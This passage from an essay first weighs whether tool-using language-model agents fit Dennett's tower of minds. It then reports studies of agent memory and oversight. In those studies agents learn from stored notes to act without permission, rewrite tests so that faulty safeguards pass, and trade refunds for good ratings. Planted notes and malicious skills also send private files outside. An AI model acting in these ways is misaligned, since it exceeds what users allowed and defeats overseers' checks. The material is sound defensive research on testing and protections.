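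The line between model and software may also shift. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, companies increasingly train models on the outcomes of long sequences of tool calls, so that a model learns for itself when to retry or stop. Companies may also sell the model and harness as a single product, which would hide the division from users without removing it.

### Four cases, five tests

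The table below treats the model as the user and everything outside the weights as a tool, because most of the experiments compare a model with and without a particular tool. The bare model is an exception, since its tools are the words and methods it learned in training. The columns for notes and skills cover only what these add.

| Test | Bare model | With interpreter and retrieval | With persistent notes | Writes and revises skills |
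|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inherits tools from others | Yes | Yes | Only if others wrote the notes | Only if others wrote some of the skills |
| 2. Tools improve its proposals | Presumably | For some models | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| 3. Tools improve its checks | Weakly | Yes | Unmeasured | Probably |
| 4. Can improve its tools | Within one task | Within one task | Partly | For some models |
| 5. Practice changes what it can do without them | No | No | No | No |

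A bare model passes the test of inheritance because people designed the words, numerals and methods in its training text. A tool-using agent also inherits an interpreter written by programmers, and the documents it retrieves were usually written by other people. An agent doesn't inherit the notes it writes itself, but another agent can. Gemini Flash played using notes written by GPT-5.6, and AutoGPT was given skills that Voyager had written for itself.

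Nobody can measure how much words improve a bare model's proposals, because a language model without words would propose nothing. An interpreter helped o4-mini a lot but barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. Notes helped Gemini Flash a lot in its puzzle games, but trading agents that drew lessons from single episodes did better with their notes switched off. In SkillFlow, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with its own skills, while GPT-5.3 Codex did worse. All these results combine any improvement in proposals with any improvement in checking.

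**Checks.** A bare model can criticise its own draft, but it uses the same weights for the draft and the criticism, so it may miss its own errors. An interpreter supplies a result the model did not write, which is how the leap-year tests exposed two plausible but wrong programs. An agent could also check its work against a note about the shop's discount rule, but the experiments did not measure this use of notes separately. Skills can include checks, as the shop's `check-thresholds` skill does, but nobody has isolated how much these checks contribute.

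**Improving the tools.** A bare model can refine a method while it works, but the refinement is lost when the context ends. An interpreter lets the model repair its program within the task but does not change the interpreter itself. GPT-6 Astra designed a notation for its notes, whereas the trading agents could not reliably revise an outdated rule. Opus 4.6 improved with a skill library it could rewrite, but several other models in the same benchmark did not.

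With fixed weights, a model without its tools or external memory keeps nothing from its practice once the context is gone. An agent that loses its interpreter has to go back to calculating in text, one that loses its notes has to find the same facts again, and one that loses its stored skills has to work out the same procedures again. Only further training of the weights would let the model itself retain what it practiced.

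If the notes belong to the creature, the last row changes. Suppose an agent uses its interpreter to find that the digits of 7²⁰ add up to 76, and notes the result. A month later it can give the answer without the interpreter, so practice with one tool has changed what it can do without that tool. Erasing the notes would then damage the agent itself, much as Dennett thinks taking old people out of their homes separates them from parts of their minds. Unlike a pupil who learns to calculate by practising on an abacus, though, the agent has learned only one answer.

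### Are such agents Gregorian in the full sense?

An agent that loads a hydrologist's skill and runs the resulting program literally fits Dennett's short definition of a Gregorian creature in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), because it imports a mind tool from its cultural environment and the definition doesn't mention a biological body or a childhood.

A Gregorian creature must also be Popperian, meaning that it can test an action before taking it. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes small wheeled "Copybots" that watch one another through a camera and imitate the movements they see. Copying errors created new movements. In one run, a robot badly copied a triangular path as an angular figure of eight, other robots copied that accurately, and it became the dominant pattern. The Copybots therefore have traditions, but they are not Gregorian because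 they can't test a movement before making it.

Winfield's later robots do better on this point. Each contains a simulation of itself and its surroundings. It typically tries about 30 possible next actions in the simulation, looking ten seconds ahead, and repeats the process every half second.

A language-model agent has two rough equivalents of an inner environment for testing actions. It can write out a plan, predict a problem and drop the plan before calling a tool, or it can run a risky program in a sandbox. The sandbox is an odd equivalent because it is outside the model, but bad ideas can fail there without harm. The written predictions are less dependable. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a model trained on records of what people did may write fluently about a course of action and still misjudge its own ability to carry it out.

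The stronger objection is that tools don't change an agent in the lasting way that Dennett describes in people. He thinks that words entering a child's brain reshape structures that are already there, whereas a skill file entering a context window leaves the weights θ unchanged. The agent still meets Dennett's short definition, but calling it a Gregorian creature "in the full sense" goes too far.

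### Was the model Gregorian before it had any tools?

If training on human text already gives a language model mind tools, attaching a code interpreter may only add more of them. *Born at the Top*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI system, states this view in Dennett's terms. Its narrator says it was "constructed from the third floor down", starting at the Gregorian floor of Dennett's tower rather than climbing up to it.

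One of Dennett's cases lends this some support. Brother John, a French Canadian monk, had epileptic seizures that left him conscious but unable to use or understand language, even silently, for minutes or hours. During a seizure he could still operate a tape recorder without telling himself which button to press. The psychologist Merlin Donald took this as evidence that people can think in sophisticated ways without language. Dennett replied that Brother John had first learned such skills through language. He compared such thinking to barefoot waterskiing, which may be possible only briefly and after preparation with skis on.

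A model without its tools resembles Brother John during a seizure, because what remains in each case is already a product of culture. The score S₀ in a with-and-without experiment therefore always reflects some cultural influence.

But Dennett's account also requires something for the words to attach to. He cites research suggesting that children already have partly formed concepts of owning and giving when they learn the words for them. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, he complained that AI researchers described their systems without saying which abilities depended on having learned a natural language. Nearly all of a language model's abilities depend on it, so the model has no earlier Popperian mind for the words to improve.

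It is also unclear who the tool user would be. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, calls pure language models "agent smoothies" because they blend the words of millions of people with different views. A chatbot may respond angrily to an insult, but the anger disappears if the insult is deleted from its context. Buckner says pure models lack, among other things, long-term goals and memories that last between conversations. He has models like GPT-3 in mind and allows that the description may not fit later ones. Persistent notes supply some of what is missing, so this objection is stronger against a model alone than against an agent that keeps notes.

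### Is the model itself the tool?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the usual talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". In their view, a model is a new technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated, and they compare it to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making.

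Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural if it changes how ideas pass between people, as printing did. Ideas never pass directly from one mind to another. They first have to take some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. He thinks that language models also change how ideas are passed on, and that they are more a new form of information retrieval than minds. In Gregory's terms, the model would be the scissors and the person typing would be the user.

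This fits much of the evidence, such as Voyager's reliance on what GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft. It fits less well with the programs Voyager wrote after several failures in the game, because nobody had put those exact solutions into the store.

A tool can also use tools itself. The shop's programmer uses the agent to fix a discount, and the model uses a test and a page of notes to do that job. *From Text to Life* (2024) treats language models as actors that take part in human culture, and points out that the Go program AlphaGo changed how people play the game. Changing culture doesn't show that something uses tools, since printing changed culture without using any of its own. Unlike a printing press, the agent chooses its next tool based on the last result.

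Dennett recommended taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, when this works better than other ways of predicting it. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* notes that anyone can do this with a hammer but learns nothing by it. The stance is useful with the shop's agent, because someone who assumes that the agent is trying to make the test pass can predict, without knowing anything about neural networks, that it will open pricing.py. The claim by Farrell and colleagues is therefore more persuasive for a bare model than for an agent running in a loop.

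### Does it have any agency of its own?

Some philosophers hold that an agent must be more than a system that selects actions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, assess language models against three conditions drawn from embodied theories of mind, which tie thinking to having a living, acting body:

- **Individuality:** an agent is a product of its own activity. A model is not, and its activity does not even directly affect it.
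- **Normativity:** an agent generates its own goals and standards. A model does not.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** an agent is the source of its dealings with the environment and keeps them going. A model meets this condition only in part.

They conclude that a language model is a "library-that-talks", an automaton that can converse without being an autonomous agent.

Tools and memory weaken parts of this argument. An agent that rewrites its skills is affected by what it did earlier, and the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were partly products of their ancestors' activity, though their weights were not. An agent can also keep working through dozens of tool calls after one request, although a person had to make the request. The point about goals is harder to answer, because Voyager chose its own tasks, but only in pursuit of a goal that the researchers had written into its prompt.

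This matters for Dennett's scheme because he defines a Smart Move as one that is better for the creature making it. The discount repair was good for the shop. If the agent has no interests, its moves can be smart only by someone else's standard. One can still test whether tools help it meet that standard, as all the experiments do, but calling the agent a "creature" then implies more than the evidence supports.

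Other definitions of agency have weaker requirements. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) uses a thermostat as its example of a simple agent, since it has a sensor, a switch and a crude model of how one affects the other. A bare language model doesn't meet even this definition because it has no connection to the world, but a model in a harness does. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) also defines agents by how they interact with their environment, without first requiring that they be alive or conscious. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the word "agency" should mean. It still helps to distinguish the three conditions, because engineers can give a model a memory or a longer loop much more easily than they can give it interests.

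Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person and a language model together can produce what they call midtended agency. The model can help form the person's intention, whereas a hammer only helps carry out an intention the person already has. For example, someone who accepts a model's suggested ending to a half-written letter may commit themselves to something they had not planned.

### Only a matter of degree?

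Most entries in the table are partial, which suggests that sorting agents into kinds may be a mistake. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats agent designs as regions of one continuous space, according to how much control lies inside the model. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett says that human minds differ from those of other animals by a "huge degree", not metaphysically. Yet he also takes humans off the scale of intelligence that ranks the pig above the lizard. He evidently thought that a difference of degree could be large enough to justify a separate floor.

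The measured differences for agents are much smaller. Across eleven models in SkillFlow, self-written skills added 1.8 points on average. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench scores were 11 points higher when improved agents made the changes than when the starting agent made them all. Human-written skills and strong notes have produced much bigger gains, but those come from inheriting designs, which is the ordinary Gregorian advantage. On present evidence, a difference only in degree explains the results better than a new category would.

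### Dennett's doubts about comprehension

Dennett wrote about the prospects for machines at the end of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. According to The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, he expected computers to become steadily more competent but doubted that they would soon comprehend what they were doing. He thought they lacked the autonomy and social practices from which human comprehension grew.

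This doubt does not by itself rule agents out as Gregorian creatures, because Dennett also held that children use words before they understand them. But it does raise the question of whether an agent has any grasp of why its tools work. We can't tell from the finished product. A child could watch a weaverbird and build an identical nest by the same steps, and Dennett thought the processes in their brains might still have very little in common.

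He preferred experiments with unusual obstacles. Beavers hate the sound of running water, and plastering mud where they hear it looks like good engineering in a stream. But when a researcher played recordings of the sound through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

Several experiments have done something similar to agents, sometimes by accident. The solver that ran a script for converting millimetres without checking the units behaved rather like the beavers. So did the Minecraft agents that got stuck when Yu and Lu changed the recipes, though another agent, ADAM, worked out the new recipes by experiment. The results therefore vary with the agent's design as well as its model.

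The social practices Dennett had in mind include comparing notes. He remarked that even if chimpanzees are natural psychologists, they never dispute each other's conclusions or ask for the reasons behind them. Agents can at least exchange reasons in words. In Zhuang's experiment, checking by other agents helped good solutions accumulate more than any other part of the system did. This is a limited version of what people do, since those agents were checking answers to mathematics problems and had nothing of their own at stake.

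### A language model as inner speech

Buckner suggests using a language model as one part of a larger mind, where it would do the job that inner speech does in people. Other neural networks would handle perception, memory and imagination, and the language model would help to coordinate them. He prefers this approach to asking whether a language model is already a mind.

He bases this on a disagreement between two developmental psychologists about young children who talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation, which children grow out of as they learn to talk to others. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems. A child learning to tie shoelaces has to remember the order of the steps while paying attention to the laces, and a rhyme about rabbit ears makes both easier. In Vygotsky's account, the speech later fades to a mutter and then becomes silent thought.

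Under this proposal, the creature is the whole system, and the language model is one of its mind tools. This restores the usual order of Dennett's floors, because the system would be able to perceive and plan before it gained words. If the other networks also learned from the words, the system might eventually do some tasks without the words, as the fifth test requires.

Winfield and Blackmore propose a small version of this with "Storybots". A robot would simulate an action, then describe the result aloud, for instance "If I turn left, I will hit the wall." A second robot would convert the sentence back into an action and run it in its own simulation. It would learn about the wall without hitting it or having thought of turning left itself. The simulation already works, but Winfield and Blackmore present the storytelling as a plan for further experiments.

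### What would another floor need?

Dennett's floors differ in where a creature tests its options and where its information comes from. Popperian creatures test options internally, and Gregorian creatures also use information that others have designed. By this standard, a new floor needs a new place for testing or a new source of information, so a larger collection of tools is not enough.

Dennett himself went one step further. In both *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, which he first gave as a lecture in 1992, and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he put science at the top of the tower, as generate-and-test done deliberately and with foresight. Science depends on records, because people can't learn from a mistake unless they can go back and examine it. High-speed photography let scientists study events too fast to see, and he thought language had done something similar for thought. Science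 also depends on making mistakes in public, so that other people can help correct them. Dennett didn't name the inhabitants of this floor. Winfield (2007), in *Walterian Creatures*, calls them "scientific creatures", but isn't sure they need a separate floor.

Agents have an advantage with records, since every tool call and result is already written down. The Darwin Gödel Machine made good use of such records in looking for improvements. Public correction is rarer. If one agent writes a misleading note about the shop's pricing rules, the note may survive for months because no one else has reason to check it.

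Winfield proposed a different addition, Walterian creatures, named after W. Grey Walter, who built early autonomous robots. He described them as smart tools that have "left the toolbox". These artificial creatures would be able to redesign their own bodies. For example, a robot on an unfamiliar planet could simulate the evolution of new parts and then build them, as if a person who fell into a river could grow gills before drowning. It could also download any skill that another robot had learned.

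Parts of this now exist in software. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their tools for reading and editing files, the closest thing they have to hands. Any agent can download a skill file, but that doesn't ensure it can use the skill, as was the case for the weaker models with Odyssey's library.

People have always made and improved mind tools, and Winfield's summary of Dennett describes Gregorian creatures as toolmakers, so an agent that writes its own tools does not introduce a new principle. An agent that writes a skill takes most of its ideas from weights trained on human text and tests them with an interpreter that humans wrote. Even an agent that improves the tools it uses to make further improvements fits Dennett's description of learning to think better about what to think about next.

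Winfield's idea of downloading skills comes closer to a new principle. A human apprentice has to practise what a master already knows, so each generation repeats much of the work. Books can be copied exactly, but each reader still has to learn how to use them. If many copies of a model could each learn something different and then merge what they had learned into one set of weights, an ability could spread without each copy having to practise it. Voyager, SkillFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept their models' weights fixed, so none of them tested this.

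## What does a growing toolkit change for testing and oversight?

An agent with fixed weights can behave differently from one month to the next because its external memory changes with use. If a company tests an agent with an empty memory before release, the results apply only to those weights with an empty memory. Six months later, its customers may be using the same weights with hundreds of notes and skills that did not exist during the test.

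An agent's conduct can change as well as its ability. Suppose the online shop's agent has learned where the pricing rules are and that the programmer dislikes being asked for permission. Knowing where the rules are makes it faster at repairs, but if someone later asks it to issue refunds, it may do so without asking permission.

### How to test what an agent has stored

The with-and-without comparison used so far for ability can cover conduct too:

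1. Save a read-only copy of the external memory, and record which model and harness go with it.
2. Run a fixed set of tasks with the memory empty.
3. Run the same tasks with the memory as it stands.
4. Run them again with selected items removed.
5. In every run, record both whether the agent succeeded and whether it did anything unacceptable.

The tasks have to stay fixed because an agent's ordinary work changes over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from the months before the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. Violations increased whether or not the agent had a memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze copies of the memory at regular intervals and tested the agent on the same requests with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory only if the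 agent broke a rule with the memory, behaved safely without it, and used unsafe content traceable to something it had retrieved. This is a careful way to detect harm, but it doesn't count cases in which memory prevents a violation.

Average results can hide serious losses. Lin and colleagues tested whether trading agents kept an earlier ability while learning other things. Agents using the SkillOpt method got worse in 20.8 per cent of cases, compared with 23.6 per cent for the baseline, but when they did get worse, they lost nearly twice as much as the baseline did. A company whose customers each have their own agent would therefore need to test many memories, since a sample of one or two could easily miss the serious losses.

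Rare misconduct also takes many runs to find. If an agent does something harmful in 1 per cent of runs, the probability of seeing no harm in 100 independent runs is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

It takes about 300 runs to bring this down to 5 per cent.

Once a tester has found harm, removing items can help locate the cause. If one item out of 100 is responsible, the tester can remove half of them, see whether the harm stops, and keep halving the remaining candidates, which takes at most seven rounds. This doesn't work if two items contain the same bad advice, because either is enough to cause the harm.

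### Harm without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent work through SWE-bench Verified three times and distil strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so in about a quarter of cases it apparently neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to only 66.9 per cent.

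The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested the agent every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it became much worse, so testers would have seen no warning at round 50. Shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

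In simulated offices, Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations generally rose as the memory grew. The rate reached 30 to 50 per cent for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for one that favoured recent material. The requests were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates overstate the risk in ordinary use. In one typical failure, an agent retrieved one patient's records while answering another patient with the same illness. A wide search also lets an agent find useful old notes, so restricting it can make the agent miss them.

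In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless experience can teach an agent a bad habit. The agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and it wrote a note about this. In a new session, the agent received a high-stakes request. If it looked into the details, it would find a reason to ask the user before acting. The researchers counted how often it went ahead without asking.

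In a second experiment, the agent first repaired ten outdated tests of correct code. It then met 50 cases in which the test was correct but the code, which it could not edit, contained a faulty safeguard. It should have left the test alone and reported the fault, but it often changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown user administrator rights, and the altered test treated this as correct.

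The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model acted without asking on everyday tasks such as payments and records, or hid a faulty safeguard. "Transcript" means the agent received the full record of the earlier sessions instead of its own note.

| Model | Acted without asking: no memory | Transcript | Own note | Hid a fault: no memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
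| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 | 11 | 45 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 | 12 | 9 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Notes usually did more damage than transcripts, probably because a transcript still shows that the user was talking about a to-do file. The notes tended to record a single remark as a standing rule. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 permission notes, and it rated 93 per cent of them as broader than the user's instruction.

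The second experiment casts particular doubt on the idea that tools improve an agent's checks. The agent had a good tester but learned from experience to change it. On a separate set of 348 programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, similar notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29 to 74 per cent.

These experiments used situations designed to expose the problem, and the harness always loaded the notes, even when they had little to do with the task. Nearly all the models come from one company. Fable 5's low rates suggest that a model can learn to give such notes appropriate weight, although its safety filter cut short many of its sessions in the second experiment.

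Self-made tools carry a related risk. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked a harmless archive and could save a tool for the job. The next archive might contain file paths crafted to reach outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the second task went wrong 65.5 per cent of the time. In about half of those cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. We can't tell from this figure whether reuse is riskier than writing new code each time, because that would require a comparison with agents that had no saved tool.

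### Planted notes and malicious skills

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by getting harmful text into an agent's memory and waiting for the agent to retrieve it during an innocent task. The text might arrive in an email, on a web page or in a skill from a public collection. Unlike an ordinary malicious instruction, it can still affect the agent after the session in which it arrived ends.

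Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested agents by mixing malicious tasks with ordinary ones and deleting everything between tasks except the skill library. In their example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and has it saved as the team's standard. Much later, someone innocently asks for the standard set-up. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method in the study stored unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session of harmless tasks, and 15 caused harm there. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent.

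Agents are also poor at spotting malicious code written by others. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. None of the six models refused more than 7.3 per cent of the time. When told to check for safety first, two of them refused about 69 per cent of the time.

A shared library can do harm even if none of its content is malicious. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models access to the same 10,000 selected public skills. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini gained about 4 points, while the stronger GPT-5.5 lost 1.7. The loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but a company that changes its model can't assume that its old library will still help.

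### Provenance, review, permissions and versions

Provenance means recording where each item came from, who or what changed it, and which tasks used it. If a skill turns out to be harmful, this record helps an engineer find other skills based on that skill. Review can happen before the agent stores an item and again before it uses one. SkillsVote, for example, allows a change to its library only if part of a task succeeded and produced a reusable discovery.

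Stricter review can block useful changes as well as harmful ones. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, a stricter rule for accepting new skills halved the share of updates that made performance worse, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent. But it also missed improvements in 16.5 per cent of cases, while the open rule missed none.

Permissions limit the damage when review fails. Badhe and colleagues describe a rule under which a skill may run only if the current job already permits every tool the skill needs:

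T_skill ⊆ T_permitted.

A skill for repairing discounts could then read and edit files but not send them to an outside address. Under this rule, the agent could still hide a fault by rewriting a test, since that requires only permission to edit.

Versioning means keeping earlier copies so that an engineer can undo a change. SafeEvolve, a system by Mao and colleagues, combines a record of each skill's history with review and the removal of skills linked to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that a repaired skill is still useful and can suspend a doubtful skill instead of deleting it. The next table compares both versions with other protections for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on harmless tasks in a new session.

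| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill (%) | Caused harm (%) | Completed the work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness checks only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills and a separate watcher) | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but each row covers only 150 tasks. It caused harm in six, SecureClaw in seven and SafeEvolve-UP in eight. SafeEvolve also completed the least work. Its clearest advantage is that the agent rarely retrieved unsafe skills, whereas SecureClaw's rules seem to have stopped many of them from doing harm after retrieval. Checking only whether skills were useful removed more than half of the harm and increased the amount of completed work.

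All of these protections depend on knowing where agents keep information. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. The board was an unplanned, shared external store, and a copy of each agent's official memory might not have included it.

### Is readable text a faithful guide?

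Written notes and skills are easier to inspect and correct than weights. An engineer can search them and compare this month's version with last month's. A company can restore an earlier version of the notes, skills or weights, but it can't easily find and remove the weights responsible for one habit. Restoring old notes doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has rewritten a test to accept a fault, the test stays wrong and will fail when somebody corrects the code.

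A script is usually a better guide to what an agent will do than a written instruction, because the interpreter runs the code exactly as written. The reader still has to foresee which inputs the script will receive, and malicious code can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. With a written instruction, the reader also has to predict how the model will interpret it.

Liang and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which permission notes will make an agent act unsafely. Agents acted unsafely 86.0 per cent of the time with the broadest notes and 79.1 per cent of the time with notes that looked fairly narrow, so an auditor who deleted only the broad ones would have prevented little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote permission notes as standing rules only 15 per cent of the time, far less often than the Claude models did, but its notes made it act unsafely more often than theirs did.

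Summaries can mislead a human reader as well as the agent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a case in which one email offered an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offered a second employee £25,000. The agent's memory condensed these into a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. The summary doesn't look alarming unless the reader checks it against the emails.

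*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can make stored knowledge increasingly inaccurate. It proposes measuring this drift by comparing the memory's vector with that of an accurate reference record. This could catch a large change of subject but, like similarity search, would probably miss a discount threshold changing from ten items to eleven.

An auditor who reads an agent's stored records one at a time can miss a problem, because sometimes no single record is at fault. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also gave agents a stored workflow that would expose passwords or similar secrets, and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records. Violations became more frequent as the harmless text grew, in all seven combinations of model and software they tested.

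Checking the text an agent retrieves for a particular request, just before the model answers, may be more informative than reading its whole memory. A monitor that did this caught 97.0 and 98.4 per cent of memory-related violations in two simulated offices, although its reported scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. Reading the whole memory is still useful for deciding what to test. If the shop's agent has a note to update any test that disagrees with the code, an auditor can't tell from the wording alone whether following it will hide a pricing fault. They can test this by running the same tasks with the original memory and with a copy that lacks the note.
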